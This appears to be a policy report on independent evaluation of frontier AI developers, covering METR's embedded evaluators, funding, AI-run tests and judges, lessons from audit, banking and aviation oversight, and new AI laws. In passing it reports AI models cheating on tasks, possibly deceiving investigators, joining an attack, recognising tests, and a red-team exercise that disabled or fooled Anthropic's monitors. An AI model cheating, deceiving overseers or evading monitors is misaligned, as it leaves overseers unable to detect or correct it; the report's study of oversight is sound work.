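METR's position at Anthropic probably goes beyond an AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit in one respect, because the evaluators can follow events over time instead of sampling old records. It falls short of AAL-3, which puts no part of the company off limits to the auditor. OpenAI's assessors will see some evidence of the kind AAL-2 requires, especially about training, but only on the subjects in their agreements.

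One difference between the two programmes is whether they cover the claim that nobody used a model internally before its risk review. METR could check this by looking for early use in Anthropic's internal systems and asking the people likely to have tried the model. None of OpenAI's four assessments covers the claim. More broadly, Zvi points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei wanted embedded evaluators mainly so that they could check this kind of compliance.

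Internal incidents are another gap. ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Apollo may find some of these incidents when it examines internal use, and METR may trace the origins of others to the training run. But METR originally proposed studying the incidents themselves, and an outside account would be very useful while OpenAI and the state dispute what they mean.

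Staff numbers limit Anthropic's programme too. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026). He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Whether he is right depends on the task. Six people working full time provide 78 person-weeks in a quarter, 26 times as much as METR's March exercise at Anthropic. That exercise covered most of what Charnock and colleagues would want to know about whether monitors cover agents' activity and catch bad behaviour. Six people should therefore be enough to keep watch on monitoring, but not to judge every important practice at the company each quarter, since METR needed about 11 weeks to investigate automated research alone.

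That investigation is the best evidence so far on whether an evaluator with deep access will publish unwelcome conclusions. METR published its conclusion about the early-warning threshold, but Anthropic removed some key findings from the published version. The work must have begun by late August, well before the October announcement, so the investigation is only partial evidence about the new arrangement.

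Publication did not settle what Anthropic had to do next. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious unresolved disagreements go to an oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, that the company publish a plan listing the recommendations it will adopt, and that evaluators then check whether the changes worked. The monitoring exercise at OpenAI ended before that last step. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. Evaluators who stay at a company can test repairs themselves and retest them after the company changes the system.

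OpenAI's assessors have had little time to produce results. Even if Transluce and Apollo had both started on the day of the announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in the middle of March 2027. Their reports will show how much evidence OpenAI allows them to publish, but will be less useful for judging whether the company left something out, because evaluators who see only selected models, periods and employees have few ways of noticing what is missing.

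Both companies also choose who evaluates them, which experts told Reuters threatens independence. If an evaluator writes a harsh report and the company then invites someone else, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company wanted different expertise or a more lenient reviewer. A minimum term for evaluators, with published reasons for ending it early, would make that easier to judge.

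## People, money, time and the use of AI to evaluate AI

By late November 2026 METR had six people working inside Anthropic and an agreement to study OpenAI's largest training run. According to its list of updates, it also published six evaluations, reviews and other documents between 22 September and 5 November. It did this with fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to METR's website (cited in CNBC, 2026). To do much more, evaluators this size will have to hire people, get more time with each model, or hand more of the work to AI.

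### Funding has grown faster than staff

In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. CNBC compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the US tax authorities for 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years, while the tax filing covers only one. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a funding initiative housed at TED, which is more than METR reported receiving from all its donors that year.

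$71 million is a lot for METR, even over several years. In November 2025, METR estimated that each of its main areas of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. If an employee costs $500,000 a year, METR's staff of 50 costs $25 million a year, and the commitments would cover them for almost three years, not counting computing.

Staff numbers have risen more slowly. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and about 30 in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that when METR had about 35 employees, Beth Barnes said it was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the problem was talent, not money. The article also says METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

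METR was more cheerful in its progress report for March to June, writing that strong interest from candidates had helped it hire excellent researchers. It wrote the report for its donors, so it had a reason to be upbeat, but both accounts can be true, because METR may be pleased with its hires and still be unable to find enough of them.

Embedded work uses up staff quickly. METR's website lists 25 technical staff below its leadership. METR would need 24 people to place six in each of the four companies it covered in the Frontier Risk Report.

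Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it would make the shortage worse, because an expert on monitoring could serve only one company at a time instead of several.

METR also competes for researchers with the companies it evaluates. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles and other public sources, that 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full time on safety. The estimate for Anthropic alone, 119 people, is more than twice METR's entire staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own.

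Other evaluators have grown quickly. Vals AI, a for-profit company, went from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Inc. Russia reports that Vals AI's revenue was eight times its 2025 level. The company does some work on biological and cyber risks, but it mostly tests how well models handle law, finance and software jobs. Its growth therefore suggests that evaluators can do more testing, but it is weaker evidence that they can find people to investigate a developer's training or monitoring.

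Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio tripled the size of its AI team in 2025, which let it run several large projects at once. The larger team still had only four business days with OpenAI's Astra.

Anthropic and Accenture are making the largest investments, with each expecting to spend at least $1 billion over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* links the money to their evaluation partnership, while Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes it as investment in AI safety, which could include Anthropic's own research. Under either description, the money is not a budget for outside evaluators.

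Anthropic's partnership with Accenture could add evaluation capacity for the whole industry. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the partnership is not exclusive and that Accenture will also work with other developers. A large consulting firm can assign existing staff to evaluations, but it needs people who understand how companies train frontier models.

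### What governments add

Governments get much of their testing capacity from the same small group of organisations. The European Commission awarded part of a contract for technical help with AI safety to a consortium led by FAR.AI, which also worked on UK AISI's sandbagging study. According to SecureBio, the other members are GovAI, SaferAI, EquiStamp, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio itself. Over three years, SecureBio will supply existing biology tests, develop new ones, measure how well human experts do on them and build software to run them.

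METR has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks and receives some of its funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Counting private evaluators and government programmes separately would therefore count some experts twice.

In February 2025 the US government also brought in a private company, when its AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) chose Scale AI as its first independent evaluator. The two would design tests together, and Scale would run them for developers that volunteered. Scale's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that a government testing operation would be expensive, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. Scale had a commercial interest in that argument, though METR's hiring problems suggest that a government would also struggle to recruit.

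ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* mentions "CAISI's $10 million" in passing. If that is CAISI's annual budget, METR's commitments are about seven times as large.

None of these figures measures a government's power over developers. More staff could help UK AISI get more done in the three working days that miclchen lists for Claude Opus 4.6, but could not make Anthropic allow more time. In April 2026, Hashim objected in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* that developers still decided whether their own models were safe to release. Conversely, an agency with the legal right to demand a company's training records would gain little from them if nobody on its staff could interpret them.

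### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators say their tightest limit is the time they get before a release. Some told Axios in July that they were getting days where they used to get weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release and that he expected this to get worse. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its Astra assessment before it lost one of its five agreed days.

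These accounts come from interviews and voluntary disclosures, and they don't cover every evaluation. Evaluators who are unhappy with their treatment may be more willing to talk to reporters, and a developer may give one organisation much more time than another. The accounts show that several evaluators have had the problem, but not how long a typical test lasts or how much shorter tests have become.

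A census of testing conditions would not be hard to organise. Evaluators that follow the AEF-1 standard already answer questions about their testing conditions and conflicts of interest, and SecureBio has said it follows principles based on the standard in every model assessment. If every evaluator published how many days it was promised, how many it received and the limits on its connection, outsiders could compare developers and see whether conditions were getting worse.

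The usage caps on testers' shared connections can matter as much as the number of days. As an illustration, suppose that an evaluator can use one million tokens a minute and wants to run 170 tasks six times each:

| Tokens per attempt | Total tokens | Time at one million tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 5.1 billion | 3.5 days |
| 32 million | 32.6 billion | 22.7 days |

Both budgets come from METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An evaluator with the six calendar days that SecureBio had could finish the smaller run if nothing broke, but not the larger one. More money would not help, because the developer sets the cap.

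Computing costs are rising, on top of the cost of building and timing longer tasks. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from testing a model to testing a whole system and then several agents together. An evaluator would therefore have to repeat these broader tests more often to get equally precise results, even as it has less time to run them.

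Lawrence Chan attributed the short windows, limited connections and expensive tests to the voluntary nature of access. METR's record partly supports him. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* shows that three of METR's nine model evaluations in 2025 had no company involvement. Those three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights. Anyone with enough computing power can test such a model for as long as they like, though only after its release. With closed models, the developer decides when evaluators get access and for how long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

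### Who should pay

Evaluators could be funded by developers, donors, an industry levy or the state. Each source creates a different conflict of interest.

| Source of money | Example | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anthropic pays Accenture | A harsh report could cost the evaluator its next contract |
| Philanthropy | METR and Epoch AI | Donors may have a stake in AI companies or want a particular conclusion |
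| A levy on developers | Anthropic favours "pooled" funding in the long term, but has not proposed a specific levy | Developers may try to influence whoever controls the pool |
| The state | UK AISI helps to fund METR | Governments buy AI systems and want their own companies to succeed |

Developer funding is the quickest to arrange. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. Vals AI also charges the developers whose models it tests. According to Inc. Russia, its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to students paying the College Board to take the SAT, the American university entrance exam. But the College Board has so many customers that it can lose any one of them without much harm, whereas only a few companies train frontier models.

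On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Tom's Guide attributes the letter to a group of evaluators. AFP reports three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
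- The evaluator should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture appears to fail the second condition, because it and Anthropic have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

The letter's third condition doesn't stop a developer from paying a fixed fee, whatever the evaluator finds, and then declining to renew the contract after a bad report. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the evaluator's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Longer contracts would reduce the problem, and so would letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator.

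METR avoids client fees, and it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies", because it receives free computing from developers and works on non-public models. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have also questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

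Philanthropy can also concentrate influence. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant for general support from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026. An organisation that depends on one donor for that much money could suffer badly if the donor changed its priorities.

State funding has already created a possible conflict of interest. UK AISI, one of METR's funders, planned to have METR review the accidents in UK AISI's July hacking tests. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, which lets readers judge the review for themselves. A second reviewer with no funding from UK AISI would be a better safeguard than disclosure alone.

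Under a compulsory levy, every developer would pay according to a formula, but an independent body would choose the evaluators. A levy of 0.1 per cent would raise $10 million for every $10 billion of revenue. A voluntary pool could start sooner, but a company could stop paying after a harsh report. Neither would give evaluators better access, because developers could still refuse to share their records. Andrew Freedman of Fathom wants the government to license evaluators as well, because he fears that those who depend on large developers for income would "start rubber-stamping stuff".

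### Using AI to test AI

Because experts are scarce, evaluators increasingly use AI to run tests and read the results. Petri, a free set of tools that Anthropic released in October 2025, does both. One AI model, the auditor, simulates situations in which the model under test might deceive someone, flatter a user or help with a harmful request. A second model, the judge, reads the transcripts and scores them for misbehaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research, according to Anthropic.

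This method can make alignment assessments broader, because an auditor can invent hundreds of different scenarios, which are much more informative than many repeats of the same few. But scenarios from a single auditor may share features that reveal them as tests. If the model under test learns to detect those features, the evaluator again has far fewer independent trials than scenarios.

Dish, an add-on to the third version of Petri, is meant to make tests more realistic by using the system prompt and supporting software that the model would have in real use. Only the developer can supply these for an internal model, so an outside evaluator still depends on the developer's cooperation to make its automated tests realistic.

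AI has been less useful for designing new kinds of evaluation, as METR found when it asked models to try. For now, AI can produce many variations on a test once people have decided what to look for, but the people who make that decision remain hard to replace.

### How accurate AI reviewers are

Anthropic's announcement of the new version of Petri gives no figures for how often the judge is right. METR has a small measurement of a similar tool, its monitor for cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Staff confirmed 14 of the monitor's 27 alarms, which is good enough when people only have to read 27 transcripts.

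Staff cannot tell from that figure how much cheating the monitor missed among the other 358 attempts. To estimate this, they could read a random sample of those attempts. If they read 100 and found no cheating, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor had missed no more than nine cases. Nine is still a lot compared with the 14 it caught, so they would have to read more to be sure that it had caught most of the cheating.

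False alarms become a bigger problem as the number of transcripts grows. If an AI reviewer wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the roughly 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned after its accidents, people would have 481,000 false alarms to check. At five minutes each, this would take about 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. A second AI reviewer could reduce the number of false alarms, but it would also discard some real cases. If each reviewer keeps 90 per cent of the real cases that reach it, the two together keep only 81 per cent.

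Accuracy also depends on what the reviewer can read. A METR researcher acting as a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. According to METR's progress report, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent's nearest equivalent to those notes is its reasoning text. An evaluator without access to that text cannot compensate by running more automated reviews of the output.

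An automated test can also miss a badly behaved model altogether, as Anthropic's did with Hacker-Opus.

### When the reviewer resembles the model

An AI judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is judging, especially if both come from one developer. Training may have taught both to see a certain shortcut as acceptable, in which case the judge would not object to it. A judge might also deliberately protect a model like itself. In the Hugging Face inquiry, GPT-5.6 Sol helped to analyse an attack in which its own copies had taken part. METR could not rule out deception there, and the AI analysts also made plainer errors.

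Adding a second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of serious cases, and that ρ is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same case is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

If their mistakes are unrelated, ρ is zero and they both miss the same 1 per cent of cases. If ρ is 0.5, they both miss 5.5 per cent. If they always make the same mistakes, ρ is one and they both miss 10 per cent, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

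A judge from another developer would reduce this correlation, but a competitor's model would be reading confidential transcripts. A model with public weights could run on a computer that the evaluated company controls, which would keep the transcripts within the company. It might review less well than the best closed models, so an evaluator would have to check whether its independence was worth the loss of skill.

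Measuring how often a reviewer misses misbehaviour requires transcripts for which the right answer is known. People could write or select cases of misbehaviour, mix them with ordinary transcripts, and count how many each reviewer misses. An evaluator would need about 140 cases of misbehaviour to measure a miss rate of around 10 per cent to within five percentage points. It would also have to keep adding new cases, because developers may train models to avoid the old kinds of misbehaviour and because a reviewer that recognises a planted case may read it more carefully than usual.

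In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. Anthropic therefore no longer controls changes to the tool, but when an evaluator uses Claude to judge Claude, the judge will still share blind spots with the model it is judging.

### What money can buy

More money would ease some of these shortages within a year. Others depend on experience that evaluators can only build slowly, or on access that developers can refuse unless a law requires it.

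| Need | What money can buy within a year | What takes longer | What needs the developer's consent or a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Contractors, software engineers and consultants | Researchers who can judge a company's training and safeguards | Permission to work inside the company |
| Time with a model | More testers working in parallel | Tests prepared well before the model arrives | Earlier access and longer testing windows |
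| Computing | Tokens and rented chips | Software that runs large tests reliably | Higher usage caps on unreleased models |
| Automated tests | More scenarios and more runs | New kinds of evaluation, and evidence that models do not recognise them | The system prompts and software that the company uses internally |
| Automated review | AI reviewers and people to check their alarms | A large, regularly updated set of known cases | Reasoning text and complete internal records |
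| Independence | Grants that replace client fees | A wider range of donors and evaluators | A compulsory levy, and an outside body that chooses the evaluator |
| Government oversight | Contracts with private evaluators | An experienced testing staff of its own | Power to demand models, records and interviews |

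## What other industries and new AI laws show about building inspection capacity

In several older industries, legislators have barred companies from refusing inspection. Inspections of American audit firms, banks and aircraft makers now go much deeper than they once did, and the history of these industries includes some bad failures.

That history is weak evidence of what will happen with AI. Three industries are a tiny sample, and people study them partly because inspection there survived and grew. They are more useful for showing which arrangements let inspectors find things out and how companies got around the arrangements that didn't.

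### Financial audit before and after Enron

The US securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited. For almost seventy years afterwards, the accounting profession wrote most of the auditing standards and policed its own members.

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after keeping large debts off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half for work other than auditing. Another huge accounting fraud, at WorldCom, came to light in June 2002. The next month Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned audit firms from selling several kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the firms. A levy on listed companies pays for most of the board's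 work.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act less than eight months after Enron collapsed, but building the inspectorate it created, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), took longer. The PCAOB made its first, limited inspections in 2003 and began regular ones in 2004. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. By the mid-2020s it had roughly 900 staff and a budget of nearly $400 million a year.

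PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023. Many of those audits were chosen because they looked risky, so the figure overstates how common bad audits are. But it shows that two decades of inspection had not made audits reliably good.

Audit firms also learned to prepare for inspectors. A former PCAOB employee whom KPMG had hired helped its staff obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to examine. The staff reworked some of those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

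The PCAOB's experience in China is more relevant to the problem of access. For more than a decade, it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, even though its inspectors had the skills to do so. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect. Two years later, the PCAOB reported full access for the first time.

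### Resident examiners in large banks

Federal examiners have visited national banks since the 1860s, when Congress created the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The banks pay for the OCC through fees. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, a 1991 law required a full on-site examination of most banks every year. The OCC also stationed examiners permanently at the largest banks.

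The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in early 2012, when traders in the bank's London office lost at least $6.2 billion. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had failed to follow up on reports that the traders had broken their risk limits.

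That is more than ten times as many people as METR has at Anthropic. But JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees, so METR's team is probably larger relative to company size. Having more examiners did not help much when the bank withheld information and the examiners did not pursue the warnings they had.

Examiners found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems but did not get them fixed before depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

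Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot legally turn its examiners away, and their agency can fine it or order it to change its practices. METR cannot make Anthropic act on its conclusions, but it can publish them, whereas bank examiners' findings are usually confidential. An AI inspector with a bank examiner's powers might therefore tell the public less than METR does now.

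### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The federal government began certifying aircraft in the 1920s and soon relied on private experts for some of the work. Under rules from 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could let a manufacturer choose and manage the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. By the late 2010s, about 1,500 Boeing employees were in this programme, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

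Delegation solved a capacity problem for the FAA. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than any outsider.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving faulty sensor readings. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and some FAA officials who worked on the certification did not know this.

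A House of Representatives committee examined the failure in its 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. Of the Boeing employees in this role who answered a 2016 survey, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure.

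Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual employees who do this work and by banning managers from interfering with them. The FAA itself had already begun issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. After a panel blew out of one in January 2024, the agency also sent more of its inspectors into Boeing's factories.

Frontier developers' internal safety teams resemble Boeing's delegated engineers in that they know the product best and their employer controls their careers. A regulator that relied on them would need enough experts of its own to repeat some of their tests, and employees would need a way to report problems without going through their managers.

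### Where AI differs

The three industries deepened inspection over decades, mostly after disasters. AI companies may change much more between inspections than companies in those industries do. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow 64-fold in two years, roughly the time from the passage of Sarbanes-Oxley to regular PCAOB inspections. A new inspectorate's methods could easily be obsolete by the time it finished designing them.

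Inspectors in other industries also have fairly definite standards to check against. Accountants compare a company's books with accounting rules, and aviation engineers have detailed airworthiness standards. AI evaluators have no agreed limit on how often a monitoring system can fail and no accepted test of whether a model is aligned, so even an auditor with full access could struggle to say whether a company had passed.

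After Enron, the PCAOB could also hire from a large profession of experienced auditors, which AI evaluation does not yet have.

Like AI systems, products in other industries can behave differently when someone inspects them. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where some cars released up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

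The equivalent for AI would be to examine records of ordinary use as well as staged tests. This would be harder than it was with Volkswagen, because its engineers had written the deception into the software, where investigators could eventually find it, whereas if a model picked up such behaviour by accident, there would be no written instruction to find.

### Rules already in place

The **European Union** has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. For these evaluations, it can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15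 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

The Commission can evaluate a model only if it shows that documents were not enough to judge whether the company had complied, or that it is investigating a systemic risk, so it cannot use this power for routine inspections. The act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

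Routine outside testing comes from the Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues tried to define more precisely in their three levels. A company is exempt from this testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It is also exempt if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one, so a shortage of evaluators can weaken the duty to test.

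Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits, unlike the earlier laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement covers frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

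The first audits are due from 1 January 2028. The technology supplier Carahsoft describes them as checks on whether a company follows its own published safety framework. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a move from requiring companies to document their practices to requiring proof that the practices work as intended. But an auditor can confirm that a company follows its framework without judging whether the framework is good enough.

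SB 315 limits this problem by specifying what a framework must cover. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists risk assessment, cybersecurity, outside evaluation and the risks of using models internally. The Illinois attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.006 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, so bad publicity would probably worry it more.

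New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the amended New York act and in California's SB 53. New York's penalties also reach $1 million and then $3 million. The act requires safety frameworks and incident reports but not an annual outside audit, so the state will depend mainly on what companies report.

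California has tried to improve the supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 9 September, a state agency must set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), explicitly says that no developer has to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

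An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813 would have created a commission to publish both minimum standards and "advanced safety standards" for AI systems, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law includes neither set of standards, but it gives companies a modest reason to commission an audit, because courts can treat one as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence when someone sues over harm from an AI system.

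Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. A signatory can design its own narrow programme and claim that this complies with the accord, and no court could order it to do more.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

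The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would come closest to giving AI evaluators the position of bank examiners. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

The original text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up two kinds of outside review. Large frontier developers would have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether their frameworks and practices were adequate. This review would cover internal use as well as public release, and developers would have to give the organisation timely access to unredacted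 records, systems and staff.

The bill sets out what happens after each assessment:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time.
2. Within 14 days the company tells the verifier how it will respond to any recommendations.
3. Within another seven days the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
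4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

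Under these rules, the company could no longer stop the government from seeing a harsh conclusion. It could still redact trade secrets from the public version, but officials could read the full report and challenge a redaction as too broad. If these rules had applied to METR's November investigation, the government could have read the findings that Anthropic removed.

The verifier's recommendations would not automatically bind the company. The company could be fined for failing to respond, but the bill sets no specific fine for responding inadequately. The department could write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances. Without such rules, a serious but not imminent problem could remain unresolved for months, as many did at Silicon Valley Bank.

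The legal test would also be hard to apply. It asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. As an illustration, suppose that a model brings benefits worth $100 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The benefits outweigh the expected loss only if

annual probability of catastrophe < $100 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 per cent

A verifier would have to know whether the probability was nearer 0.5 or 2 per cent, but no existing evaluation can measure it that precisely. METR's reviews have described risks as "low" or "very low". Two competent verifiers could study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

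Another weakness is that verifiers may lack usable records. In an Accounting Today opinion article, *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The bill gives verifiers access to a company's records and requires both sides to keep the evidence behind each assessment for five years. But its audit provisions do not specify which everyday records the company must create, such as logs of who used a model. Without those logs, a verifier could not use them to check whether the company had used a model internally before a risk review.

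### Who would oversee the evaluators

The bill would have the Commerce Department license verifiers. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit their methods and staff qualifications. They could use specialist subcontractors but would remain responsible for the whole assessment. The department could order a new assessment to check earlier findings, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers.

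A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This discourages rubber-stamping, but it also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable problem in case one later proves serious, and the most important warning could get lost in a long list. Injured people would have little recourse against licensed verifiers, who would be immune from lawsuits except over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

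The independence requirement could exclude many of today's evaluators, which depend on developers for fees or free computing. Strict rules would shrink an already small pool of evaluators, but lenient rules could let verifiers depend financially on the companies they check, as Enron's auditor did. Each company would also choose its own verifier.

Brundage and colleagues propose that the independent overseer be a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could probably change its methods and hire experts more easily than a government department. They also suggest several grades of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities, so that an organisation qualified to test biological risks would not automatically qualify to inspect computer security. They recommend waiting periods when people move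 between auditors and AI companies, to guard against the kind of leak that helped KPMG.

Accreditation could begin before Congress acts. Governments could buy AI systems only from companies with suitable audits, and insurers could ask for audits before covering AI risks. These incentives would work best on companies that want government contracts or insurance, and would have little effect on a model that a company kept for its own use.

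### A comparison of the rules

The table also includes the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require the National Security Agency (NSA) to review powerful models before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor, argues that private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

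| Measure | Who must undergo assessment | Assessor | Access | Frequency | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Outside evaluators under the voluntary code; the Commission or its experts under the act | "Appropriate" for outside evaluators; API, other technical means and source code for the Commission | As part of companies' risk assessments; Commission evaluations when needed | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
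| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Independent auditor hired by the company | Access rules in the act | Every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | No compulsory outside audit | State officials receive reports | Information that companies must report | No audit schedule | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody | Designated or registered auditors, if a company hires one | Set by contract | No fixed schedule | An auditor can lose its designation |
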